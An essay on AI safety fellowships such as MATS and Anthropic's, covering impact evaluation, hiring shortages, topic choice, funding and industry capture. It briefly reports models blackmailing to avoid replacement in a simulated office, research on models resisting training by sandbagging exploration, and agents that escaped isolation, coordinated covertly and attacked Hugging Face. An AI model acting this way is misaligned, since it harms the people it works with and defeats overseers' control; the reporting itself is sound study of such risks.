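The second problem is sample size. Suppose 80% of fellows near the line are in the field later, compared with 60% of near misses. By the usual formula, a study would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true figures were 80% and 70%, it would need about 290 in each. If a quarter of each cohort counted as close to the line, a programme with 120 fellows per cohort would need three cohorts to find 80 such people and ten to find 290. Regression discontinuity needs several times as many people, because it has to estimate a trend on each side of the line. Most programmes are far smaller than this, so Thomas-Walters recommends pooling data across them.

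Pooling data across programmes could mislead, because an average over a five-week bootcamp and a six-month fellowship may describe neither. Rejected applicants from one programme also turn up in another, so a comparison with them would measure the gain over the next best option, as with the NIH's fellowships.

Eighteen months after the offer is too soon to measure outcomes for MATS. Most of its fellows extend, some for a full year, so a fellow could still be on a MATS stipend at that point, and the study would count the stipend as a success for the programme. One commenter with a background in global health suggested following people for three to five years.

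MATS's admissions also have no single cutoff that decides who gets an offer. In summer 2026, according to the unsigned analysis, about 2,200 people applied, and a language model graded applications against a set of criteria. On the main experimental track, about the top 600 by combined score went on to the mentors' rankings, which led to about 120 offers. Applicants who just made the top 600 had little chance of an offer. If making it raised that chance from zero to 4%, the fuzzy method would divide any jump in outcomes by 0.04, and random error would grow 25-fold. Comparing the last person to get an offer in each stream with the first on its waiting list would be more informative. With about 100 mentors, MATS might collect dozens of such pairs from every cohort.

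Several commenters wanted programmes to announce their outcome measures publicly before anyone looked at the data, because a programme could otherwise run the comparison privately and publish it only if the result was good. They also wanted the people who decide which jobs count as AI safety not to know who had been a fellow.

### Replies from MATS and others

Kidd's main reply was that MATS exists to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, so it picks the strongest applicants and doesn't expect every hire to depend on the program. By this standard, a fellow who would otherwise have joined the field two years later counts as a success.

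The value of bringing people into the field sooner depends on how long their work will matter. In the invented programme with 100 fellows, 10 were net additions to the field and 60 would have entered anyway. If the fellowship brought those 60 in a year sooner, without taking jobs from others, it would add 60 years of research. The 10 extra researchers would add 200 years over twenty-year careers, but only 30 if all that mattered was the next three years. Kidd expects AI systems as capable as people within a few years, and on that view earlier entry could easily be the larger benefit.

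MATS has little evidence about how much it speeds up careers. In its 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. These answers are about papers, so they don't show how much sooner anyone started a career. Thomas-Walters pointed out that a near-miss study could measure this directly, because the date of someone's first job in the field is usually public.

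Other replies were about rare, very large successes. A member of ML4Good's team said that the three best participants in a cohort often achieve more than the other twelve combined, so the programme runs mostly for their sake. A near-miss study would leave those three out. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have found a job without help, so the programme may make the most difference to people near the admission cutoff.

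In MATS's 2024 survey, a founder of Timaeus, a research organisation, thought that something like its research agenda would have come about anyway, but more than a year later. A founder of Cadenza Labs thought that probably no version of that organisation would have existed. Both could be right, but founders are poorly placed to know what someone else would have started if they hadn't.

Some commenters wanted MATS to go further and run one admissions round partly by lottery. Kidd gave several reasons against it. Time is short, so every cohort counts. MATS's main clients are its mentors, who volunteer and choose their own fellows, and the best mentors want to work only with the strongest applicants. MATS can't make them accept someone at random, and might lose them if it tried. MATS's most important results also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

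These are real obstacles to a lottery, but they don't apply to Thomas-Walters's proposed study, which would use past decisions and require nothing from mentors. A lottery could also be less disruptive than Kidd suggests. If a mentor rated two applicants equally, MATS could choose between them by coin toss at no loss to the mentor.

Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has done several detailed evaluations of MATS but has not published them. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest charitable funder of AI safety and has funded MATS. Kidd argued that its staff might judge impact better than an independent evaluator, because the work requires detailed knowledge of a fast-moving field that few people outside the funders have. One commenter objected that a funder tries to find the best available grant, which is different from measuring what an organisation changed.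 Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better still, but doubted that anyone could easily hire one.

Without seeing those evaluations, outsiders can't tell whether Coefficient Giving compared fellows with non-fellows or mainly relied on the same alumni surveys. Publishing them, even if they are rough, would let other programmes copy the method and let critics find its mistakes.

### Is the field short of junior researchers?

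Even a perfect near-miss study would not settle whether fellows displace other people, because that depends on what employers are short of. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews what people in the field wrote about hiring over roughly three years. Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. That is a large number for so small a field, but the exact proportion is unknown because the last good estimate of the field's size that Żurek found dates from 2023.

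Żurek concludes that plenty of young researchers are entering the field, but there are too few senior ones to supervise them. The field also lacks experienced operations managers, people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and grantmakers, of whom there are only 30 to 60 worldwide. Most fellowships select for research skills, so they do little to fill these gaps.

John Teichman of MATS reached a similar view after interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. He found that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations can't hire more people than they can supervise, even if they have the money, so they look for recruits who need almost no supervision. MATS gets grants to train newcomers, so its finding that newcomers are not the scarcest people is more convincing because it goes against MATS's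 interest. But Żurek draws on Teichman's interviews and on other material from MATS and Coefficient Giving, so the two accounts are closer to one source than two.

A shortage of supervisors can limit how many researchers fellowships add to a field. Suppose an organisation has two senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. It will hire six juniors whether 20 people apply or 200. Each fellow it hires takes a post that another applicant would have filled, so extra fellowships may improve its staff but won't enlarge it. If one of the juniors becomes a supervisor, the organisation can hire three more. On this view, a field gains more from a programme that turns juniors into supervisors than from one that produces more juniors.

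Short fellowships may not be a good way to develop senior people. Some of Teichman's interviewees said that three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow can work independently or only does well under close supervision. MATS's extensions of six to twelve months and its longer Residency should help with that. Some senior people could also come from outside the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* included interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were making deliberate and substantial efforts to join. Experience in another industry doesn't by itself qualify someone to supervise research, but some of them could fill the gaps in management and operations.

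Żurek puts many programmes' acceptance rates below 3%, which could mean that good juniors are plentiful. But many programmes also accept fewer people than they have room for, evidently because they believe good applicants are scarce. ML4Good, for example, may run a course for 15 people when it has room for 25, because only 15 of 100 applicants met its standard. Żurek suspects that reviewers with little time per application are rejecting promising people at random, which would mean that the talent exists but programmes are failing to find it.

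Fellowships can also help employers without adding anyone to the field. Teichman's interviewees cared most about whether they, or a colleague they trusted, had worked with the candidate, and a fellowship provides that kind of reference. Some interviewees wanted four-week trials solely to screen candidates. When 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations how people could best prepare for a job, several mentioned MATS, Talos and the GovAI and ERA fellowships. An evaluator would subtract the effect of MATS selecting able people, but for an employer that selection is part of what the programme provides.

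Demand for juniors may fall in any case. In late 2025, Teichman's interviewees expected demand for people who mainly carry out technical work to decline over the following two to five years, because AI systems can do more of that work and experienced engineers get better results from them than beginners do. They expected judgement about which research is worth doing to become more valuable. Hiring managers may already see the change.

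Employers could settle much of this from their own records. Thomas-Walters suggests looking at how long vacancies stay open, how often they are readvertised, and how many people apply for each post. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that came close to measuring displacement, 80,000 Hours, which noted that in 15 of its placements the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate. Others could do the same by asking hiring managers, when they hire a fellow, who else was on the final list and what they would have done if the fellow had never applied.

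## What AI safety fellows study and who chooses it

Whoever chooses topics for AI safety fellows strongly influences what the field works on, even if all the fellows would have joined it anyway. Several groups share that choice. A programme or company publishes a list of subjects and picks mentors, who propose projects and pick fellows. The fellows decide where to apply and, usually, which of a few projects to take.

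### How a topic reaches a fellow

For winter 2025, 87 people applied to mentor at MATS, and together they wanted 223 fellows. With help from a new advisory board, MATS took around 40 mentors and 80 fellows. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ryan Kidd said that a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers, strategists and heads of organisations rates the mentor applicants, and that these ratings largely determine who gets in. MATS then adds some mentors for variety, partly because it thinks the committee as a whole may be biased.

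Before MATS set up the board, its staff wrote that backing too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally steer the field. In winter 2023–24, MATS had about 60 fellows in a field of some 500 technical researchers.

Mentors then choose the fellows, so a fellow can study a subject at MATS only if some mentor offers it and wants that fellow. Kidd regards mentors, rather than fellows, as MATS's main clients. Applicants have some influence because they choose which mentors to apply to. MATS accepted 15% of applicants in winter 2023–24, but individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%, so some mentors, and presumably their subjects, were much more popular than others.

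How much say fellows have over the project itself depends on the stream. MATS gave these accounts of eight streams for autumn 2026:

- Mentors set the direction in two streams, and fellows decide how to carry out the work. One stream is about AI models that might scheme against their overseers, and the other is about cybersecurity tests.
- Fellows in three streams choose from a short list or a set of pitches.
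- Mentor and fellow settle on a project together in two streams, one on forecasting and one at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit.
- One biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude to design a project, subject to the mentor's agreement.

MATS tells applicants to another stream, on software that monitors AI agents for signs of scheming, that everyone will work on the same project. Most of these fellows have less freedom than the National Research Fellows of the 1920s, who wrote their own plans before they applied.

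Fellows sometimes take a research topic from one program to another. For a summer 2025 MATS project mentored by Alan Chan, Winnie Xiao measured how much money AI models could make by exploiting flaws in smart contracts, programs that move funds on a blockchain (MATS, 2025). Xiao also worked on this subject as an Anthropic fellow, with different mentors, in a project that found exploits worth $4.6 million. Xiao may well have brought the idea to Anthropic.

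### Where the mentors work

MATS's mentors work at many places besides the AI companies and Redwood Research. *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists about 60 MATS streams for winter 2027. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research each lead two. Others come from LawZero, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's organisation; the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI; and Metaculus, a forecasting site.

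According to the biographies on MATS's site, three of its biosecurity mentors work for Coefficient Giving, which has funded MATS. One of them recently became a grantmaker.

MATS's *Anthropic* lists 11 mentors in the company's single stream, so a count of streams understates the companies' role. Nine of the 11 were also among the 15 potential mentors Anthropic named when it advertised its own fellowships for May and July 2026. The method is similar too. At MATS, Anthropic's staff pitch projects at the start, fellows have about a week to try them out, and work on the assigned projects begins in the second week. Fellows can also pitch their own ideas. Fellows in this stream therefore have much the same mentors and topics as those Anthropic pays.

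The two programmes share some output. Petri, an automated tool that looks for misbehaviour in AI models, appeared as a MATS poster in summer 2025, and Anthropic lists it among its fellows' publications.

Project counts give a rough idea of how many MATS fellows have company mentors. Fellows outside the security track presented 63 posters in summer 2025, and at least 14 of these had a mentor whom MATS or Kidd has since described as working at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. This is an undercount, because MATS and Kidd have not named every mentor's employer.

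Some former fellows now choose topics for others. Eyon Jang presented a MATS project in summer 2025 on whether a model could resist training by deliberately failing to explore, and co-leads a stream in winter 2027. Sara Price, another MATS alumna, leads alignment training at Anthropic and mentors for both programmes. If fellowships have a lasting influence on fellows' research, as the NIH's training seems to have had, one cohort's topics will affect what later cohorts can choose from.

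### What the companies and other programmes ask for

The lists below come from the programmes' own announcements. SPAR, a programme run separately from MATS and the AI companies, matches aspiring researchers with mentors and labels each project by subject.

| Programme | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, safety fellows in 2026 | Supervising models more capable than people; robustness and control; "model organisms" (models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it); interpretability (how models work internally); AI welfare; security |
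| OpenAI, 2026–27 | Safety evaluation; ethics; robustness; mitigations that work at scale; safety methods that protect privacy; oversight of AI agents; severe misuse |
| MATS, winter 2027 | Empirical research; policy and governance; biosecurity; strategy and forecasting; theory; systems security; founding organisations and building the field |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | Alignment, evaluations and AI control, among others |

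OpenAI and Anthropic both list robustness, oversight and misuse as research areas. OpenAI's list adds ethics and privacy, and Anthropic's adds interpretability and AI welfare, although OpenAI says its list is not complete. OpenAI says it is especially interested in empirical work, and Anthropic's fellows work on empirical projects. MATS also supports theory, forecasting and policy, but 37 of its roughly 60 streams are in its empirical track.

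Anthropic's examples of past projects include three that came out in mid-2025, when only its first cohort had started, so they probably show what that cohort studied. In one, fellows placed 16 models from several companies in simulated offices, where some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Another project showed that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. A model that preferred owls produced sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. In the third, fellows released software for tracing some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer. All three were experiments on language models and fell within the company's published priorities.

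Those priorities have widened. Anthropic's advert for the May and July 2026 cohorts listed only two programmes, safety and security. By 1 September, USC Viterbi was also advertising newer tracks to its students in machine-learning performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Work on performance or reinforcement learning can help safety researchers, but neither is mainly about safety.

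The companies' safety lists cover how AI models behave, with little on how AI companies behave. Some projects elsewhere cover this. A MATS fellow studied how AI developers might hide or manage information about the risks of their systems, and another wrote a scenario in which a chief executive uses AI to seize power. SPAR offered a project on making companies' safety thresholds consistent, under a mentor from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. The gap resembles one in social media research, where company ties were more common in studies of users than in studies of the platforms. The gap in AI safety doesn't show that the companies avoid the subject, since they may leave it to policy researchers, and Anthropic's economics and policy track may take it up.

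### How the topics have changed

In winter 2023–24, 52% of fellows' presentations at MATS featured interpretability research. MATS thought this share was too high and planned to reduce it. In winter 2025 it deliberately took fewer projects on interpretability and more on evaluations (tests of what models can or tend to do) and on oversight and control. The table shows two later counts.

| Subject | Share of 63 posters, summer 2025 | Share of the programme, January 2026 |
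|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 33% | 18% |
| Evaluations | 22% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 17% | 26% |
| Agency | 14% | 12% |
| Governance | 13% | 10% |
| Security | Left out | 9% |

The summer 2025 shares are based on the number of posters under each heading on MATS's list. They leave out security, which had at least three posters, so the other shares are slightly too high. The January 2026 shares are the ones Kidd gave in his interview when the host asked how many mentors each category had. "Agency" includes theories of how AI agents behave and cooperate, and research on whether AI systems are sentient.

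Interpretability's share seems to have fallen by at least half. The true fall could be smaller, because a presentation that featured interpretability could be mainly about another subject. MATS also labels projects loosely. In summer 2025, it filed projects on "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, under evaluations, interpretability, and oversight and control. This could easily explain the apparent drop in oversight and control from 33% to 18% in a few months.

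MATS reported that at least four of the 40 mentors in summer 2024 worked on governance, and Kidd said in 2026 that governance's share had stayed about the same for two years.

These figures cannot be combined into a count for the whole field, because programmes label subjects differently and some projects belong to two programmes. For example, an interpretability project from MATS may also appear at Anthropic.

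### Subjects that draw few fellows

According to Kidd, governance is a small part of MATS partly because the committee has tended to give governance researchers low ratings, although many of its members work on governance themselves. Kidd thinks governance research is harder to do well, because it is less obvious what anyone could do with the results. Kidd also pointed out that other programmes specialise in governance, including those at GovAI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and that some of them are older than MATS. The small share at MATS therefore doesn't mean that few fellows study governance overall, though it does leave applicants who want to combine governance with experiments fewer places to go.

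Only four of the winter 2027 streams covered systems security, which includes protecting a company's models from theft. Research with human participants looks even rarer. None of the descriptions of the 63 posters from summer 2025 mentions interviews, surveys or experiments with people, although the descriptions are only a sentence or two long and could easily leave this out. Most of the fellows tested AI models, and several had models play the parts of colleagues or negotiators.

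Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, asked why research with people is uncommon. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. The survey covered 32 technical researchers, 26 who study AI's effects in society, 25 in governance and 10 in philosophy or similar subjects. In every group large enough to compare, researchers thought research with people would be more useful than their current practice suggests.

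Technical researchers placed less value on methods that involve people than researchers who study society did, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. When shown examples of serious present-day risks, the social researchers rated these methods 0.74 points above other methods. Technical researchers rated them about 0.42 points higher, an advantage that nearly vanished when the risk was minor or distant.

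Respondents said lack of time held them back most, followed by lack of money and difficulty finding participants. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had lost a grant and could not run a $300,000 study of people's interactions with AI. Supervisors can also be an obstacle. One interviewee's mentors opposed work with human subjects, and another planned to fit social questions into a doctorate that would still look like ordinary AI research to an adviser.

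In their discussion, Bo and colleagues conclude that AI safety fellowships are an effective way to train junior researchers but "currently reflect the field's methodological insularity". They recommend adding tracks for research with people. This conclusion is a judgement, because they did not examine what fellows at any programme study. Bo and colleagues have all done research with people or something close to it, as had most of their interviewees. They also acknowledge that their sample had too few industry researchers, given industry's influence. Still, the MATS posters suggest that they are right about that programme, at least in 2025.

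Independent programmes may find it harder than universities to fill this gap, because research with people usually needs ethical approval, and nonprofits and companies often have no formal system for it. One interviewee, a policy manager at a nonprofit, pays for student fellowships at universities instead.

### Why fellows' topics cluster

Short programmes favour work that people can finish quickly. MATS plans each empirical project to produce something definite by the end, such as a paper, a tool or a set of tests. One interviewee in Bo's study had a colleague who ran large studies of people but wanted to go back to benchmarks because "you can spend a few months and get a good result". MATS says it offers a longer Residency because foundational problems often need years of sustained work.

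However, the deadline can't explain the change in topics at MATS, which cut interpretability's share between winter 2023–24 and winter 2025 while the research phase stayed at about ten weeks. Nor can it explain why programmes of similar length study different subjects. GovAI's summer fellowship in Washington is about as long as MATS but is devoted to governance. Most MATS fellows also extend their stay, so they have more than 12 weeks to finish. The deadline better explains the shortage of studies with people, because recruiting participants and getting ethical approval can take months before research begins. Cost and the mentors' own training would have the same effect, and the survey can't fully separate these three causes.

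The supply of mentors matters, since one mentor who takes many fellows can change a programme's mix of topics. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, took 10 of the 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, after training 30 candidates for those places. In summer 2025, six of the 11 interpretability posters had either Nanda or Arthur Conmy as a mentor. But in winter 2025 MATS had more willing mentors than it could use and turned away more than half of them. The range of topics is therefore limited by the committee's judgement as well as by the number of people who offer to mentor. Kidd might reply that strong mentors are still scarce.

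Interpretability may also have been popular at MATS because applicants wanted to study it, and the published counts can't rule this out. When MATS asked the winter 2023–24 fellows what they would otherwise have been doing, 37% said research on alignment, with or without a mentor, and 21% said working for a technology company on something else. By their own account, many would not have been working on any safety topic that winter, and the answers don't show which topics the others would have picked. MATS could find out more from records it already has. The subjects of the mentors it rejected would show what the committee filters out, and applicants' rankings of streams would show what they wanted before any mentor chose them.

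The effect of funders' preferences is the hardest to isolate, because funders partly influence topics through the choice of mentors. MATS said in winter 2023–24 that the number of fellows it could support depended on its funding, which depended in part on funders' enthusiasm for its mentors. An independent committee reduces that influence but doesn't remove it, since MATS still needs the money. Coefficient Giving's staff can also influence topics directly, as mentors. Bo and colleagues suggest that funders discourage studies of people by advertising grants for technical work on alignment, and give examples from OpenAI and the British government. They did not test whether changing the adverts would lead to more of these studies.

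A company can also attract outside researchers to its questions without paying them, by publishing a useful test, and they may be right to use it. One SPAR project, which aimed to test whether AI agents understand their own situation, built on a benchmark from Google DeepMind. According to SPAR, neither of the project's mentors worked for DeepMind.

At Anthropic, the funder employs the mentors, so the two explanations are almost the same. Still, its new tracks provide some evidence. The fellowship was four months long before and after they appeared, and as a company that trains large models, Anthropic already had staff who knew about reinforcement learning and performance. So neither the deadline nor a new supply of mentors is likely to explain the new tracks. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic wanted more people working on those subjects and could add the tracks without asking a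 committee or another funder.

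## Who pays for and who hires AI safety fellows

Anthropic could expand its fellowship without persuading another funder, whereas MATS has to find someone to pay for every cohort. Fellows at both programmes also need AI models to study and, within a year or so, a job. A researcher who relies on one organisation for funding, models or a job has a reason not to annoy it, and a stronger reason if it provides more than one of them.

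### Money

The cash gifts to MATS listed in its *Financial Transparency* add up to $20.9 million for 2025. About 96% came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures supplies most of the money that Coefficient Giving directs, so the two are not really separate donors.

MATS has come to rely more on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as it has grown. In 2024 MATS listed $6.2 million in cash gifts. Between 54% and 65% came from Open Philanthropy, depending on who was behind a $660,000 gift made through a community foundation. Most of the money was a pair of grants worth $3,382,029, according to Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024). Open Philanthropy also paid $2,381,609 for the same two cohorts through a separate charity, as the title of its *AI Safety Support — MATS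 Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) indicates. Counting that grant raises its share for 2024 to between 67% and 74%. The other donors gave less in 2025 than in 2024, although MATS's listed income more than tripled.

| Programme | Who pays | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, with small gifts from others | $20.9 million in cash gifts in 2025 |
| University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory | Coefficient Giving, at least in part | $244,728 grant for the 2025 fellowship |
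| AI Safety Camp | No major funder | $60,000 to $300,000 a year |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic | About $127,000 per safety fellow in 2026, in stipend and computing |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | Amounts on the application form only |

Coefficient Giving earned its position partly by funding the field early. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it gave $250,000 in 2019 to the project that became MATS, then a side project of some students connected with Stanford. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about AI risk at the time, so a more varied set of funders was probably not available.

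Relying on one funder is still a weakness. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, MATS would lose nearly all its income at once. AI safety groups suddenly lost a large donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its charitable fund closed.

A funder this large also affects what people propose. In 2025 Coefficient Giving published a detailed request for proposals on the technical research it wanted, and raised its spending on technical AI safety from $46 million to $157 million, across more than 200 grants. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, writes that he wants to avoid treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". Raymond Fosdick asked the Rockefeller Foundation's officers for similar tact in 1934. A funder can't easily tell whether it has avoided this, because applicants adjust their plans before any grantmaker sees them.

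The two organisations also share people. Some of Coefficient Giving's staff mentor at MATS, and MATS lists Coefficient Giving among the places that have hired its alumni. Berger discloses that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. None of this is improper, and such ties are common in small fields. But a MATS fellow who criticised Coefficient Giving's strategy would be criticising the programme's funder, some of its mentors and a possible employer.

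Coefficient Giving does not sell AI models, so it doesn't directly lose money when a paper embarrasses an AI company. It still has a tie to the industry, because Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also invested that year. The fund gave MATS $289,000 in 2025. Tallinn's giving doesn't look like an attempt to protect his investment in Anthropic, because his priorities include speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

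AI companies have given MATS very little money. Anthropic donated credits worth about $35,000 in 2024, Google $100,000 in 2025, and OpenAI $120,000 of access to its products in 2026. These total about 1% of MATS's cash gifts for 2025. The companies contribute far more through their employees' time, and MATS could not easily hire replacements for the 11 Anthropic mentors in its winter 2027 cohort.

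### Access to models

Company fellows mostly work with open models and public interfaces, not internal systems, so a fellow who leaves after four months can continue the same experiments at a university.

These terms also allow some unflattering results. In the simulated-office experiment, Anthropic's own models were among those that used blackmail. Anthropic published the result and uses it to advertise the programme. This is good evidence that the company doesn't suppress every awkward finding, although a warning about the whole industry's models also supports its public argument that advanced AI is dangerous. A harder test would be whether Anthropic published a finding that its models were worse than its competitors'.

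How much fellows lose by working outside the AI companies depends on the subject. Ryan Kidd of MATS told The Cognitive Revolution that researchers at MATS and elsewhere do excellent interpretability work on openly available models, because a second-tier model today is about as capable as the best one was a while ago. Kidd thinks some work on control and oversight needs newer models. For example, research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one may need them because the supervision may fail only when the stronger model is very capable. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Most MATS fellows spend much less than their computing budget, and Kidd says almost none run short.

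Credits for a public interface solve part of the problem by letting fellows query the newest released models. Fellows still cannot look inside those models, change how a company trains them, or see what happens when the company uses them internally. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The evaluation nonprofit METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A fellow with a public account could not have discovered this. METR examined the agents' reasoning, which presumably required access to OpenAI's records.

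Joining a company doesn't guarantee access to the best models either. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI researcher David Krueger says many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study those models. But the article reports that access varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do. Some people may therefore join companies because they believe only insiders can do relevant work, even when they could do their research just as well outside.

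### Jobs

Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety. In its advert for the May and July 2026 cohorts, the company said that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. These figures are compatible, since some people turn offers down and the newer figure covers more cohorts. Applied to all 200 or so fellows, the 35% figure would mean that at least 70 had joined Anthropic, but the real number may be lower because some of the 200 are probably still in the programme.

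Data on MATS alumni are much vaguer. MATS says that over 527 researchers have trained there, and it names 24 organisations and five academic groups that have taken on its alumni. Only four are large AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta), but MATS doesn't say how many alumni each employs, so one company could have more of them than all the academic groups combined. Berger writes that MATS alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes, but he also gives no numbers.

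Some alumni have moved into work that makes AI models more capable. In MATS's 2024 survey, one of 72 respondents (1.4%) said they were doing this. MATS described three such alumni, two of whom had answered too late to be included in the statistics. One worked on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model. Another combined pretraining with alignment work at Anthropic, and the third was at a startup incubator. MATS had originally listed five people but removed two who had not finished the programme in the period the survey covered.

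Clay's quick estimate from LinkedIn profiles was higher, at about 4.5%, or around 30 fellows from nine programmes. Clay counted only people at AI companies who were not explicitly on safety teams, so the share working at AI companies in any role would be larger, perhaps much larger.

The division between safety staff and other staff is also less clear than these counts suggest. Kidd says "all safety work is capabilities work", because making a system do what people want also makes it more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Researchers developed it partly for safety, and it helped turn language models into popular products. An alumnus on a safety team could therefore do more to speed up AI development than one elsewhere in the company.

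Companies can also pay more. Kidd estimated in January 2026 that a junior engineer at a leading company might earn about $350,000, and guessed that many mid-level safety staff earn over a million. According to Kidd, METR pays over $300,000 for most jobs, while research scientists at FAR.AI, another nonprofit, earned roughly $100,000 to $170,000. Berger writes that some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies and think they would do about as much good there.

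Company teams are growing quickly too. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, while the field as a whole was growing by about 25%. At those rates, a team with 5% of the field's researchers would have 12% a year later. Such growth can't last long, but a year or two of it would be enough to change who employs the field's researchers.

### Does hiring capture the field?

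Political scientists say that an industry has captured its regulator when the regulator ends up serving the industry's interests. In 2026 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, applied this idea to AI safety. (Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways to do good, and "Moloch" is a nickname for a bad outcome that people's separate incentives produce although nobody wants it.) The post is mostly about donations from Anthropic's staff, but its author agreed with a reader that the process partly begins when the company decides whom to hire. As an argument about hiring, it has four premises:

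- AI companies offer many of the field's most attractive jobs.
- People who have those jobs, or want them, become less likely to produce findings that would hurt the companies.
- Company staff mentor newcomers, choose topics and donate money in the rest of the field, so their employers' outlook spreads.
- Other funders and employers are too small to support the researchers who disagree.

If all four are true, the field gradually loses its ability to say that an AI company should slow down or stop, even if nobody intends this. The post's author compares it to a drug company paying for the institute that evaluates its drugs, which is a problem even if the drugs are good and the researchers are honest.

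The premise about jobs is true of pay and growth, but companies do not hire most newcomers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish programmes in 2026, about 30 times the 70 or so fellows that Anthropic may have hired since early 2025. Companies may still get many of the strongest candidates. Their jobs can also influence fellows who never get one, if hundreds avoid certain subjects to improve their chances.

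The evidence that company jobs silence people is mixed. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. Employees thoroughly captured by their companies would not have signed it. However, the companies' leaders were not determined to resist what the letter asked for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Axios (December 2026). Signing a letter that their employers opposed would have been riskier and stronger evidence that employees feel free to speak.

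OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment in mid-2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left, as The Next Web recounts. Jan Leike, one of the two, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader left, and disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months.

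Leike's criticism shows that working for a company does not permanently silence people. But he made it as he left, and he then moved to Anthropic, where he is now a potential mentor for its fellows. Having several AI companies to choose from protects a researcher who falls out with one of them, much as a Mellon fellow could look for work in another industry. It gives less protection to someone whose findings are bad for every AI company. The closures also show that a company can abolish the jobs, so a field that relied on them would shrink whenever managers changed their minds.

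The November 2026 statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" is the strongest evidence against complete capture. The Center for AI Safety organised it and counted over 1,000 signatures within a week. Oliver Zhang, one of the Center's founders, also helped found MATS, so people central to the field are willing to criticise its most prominent employer. But the signatories included famous academics such as Judea Pearl and Steven Pinker, who don't need a job at Anthropic. A better test of the argument about hiring would be to count the recent fellows among the signatories and compare those who trained at companies with those who trained elsewhere.

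METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is also evidence against capture, since a nonprofit published findings that were plainly embarrassing for OpenAI. But the incident was hard to ignore. Capture would be most likely to keep studies from being started, and no public event can reveal those missing studies.

People and ideas move between the companies and the rest of the field. According to Kidd, former MATS staff now manage Anthropic's external partnerships on AI safety and helped relaunch the Astra Fellowship. Joe Carlsmith worked for the field's main funder from 2019 until late 2025, when he left to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Company employees in turn help choose the next fellows' topics by mentoring at MATS.

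People also move the other way. Evan Hubinger, a long-standing MATS mentor, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, before he joined Anthropic. People like him took the field's concerns into the company. If Anthropic and outside researchers agree, the company may have captured the field, or it may have recruited people who already held the field's views. These are hard to tell apart from outside.

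The premise about other funders and employers is weak now but could become much stronger. Coefficient Giving alone spent $157 million on technical AI safety in 2025, governments run their own institutes, and several other foundations have begun to fund the subject. Anthropic's staff may become the largest donors. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company went public in November 2026. It was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, though its share price has moved a great deal since. If shareholders gave away one ten-thousandth of that value each year, they would give $175 million, more than Coefficient Giving's $157 million.

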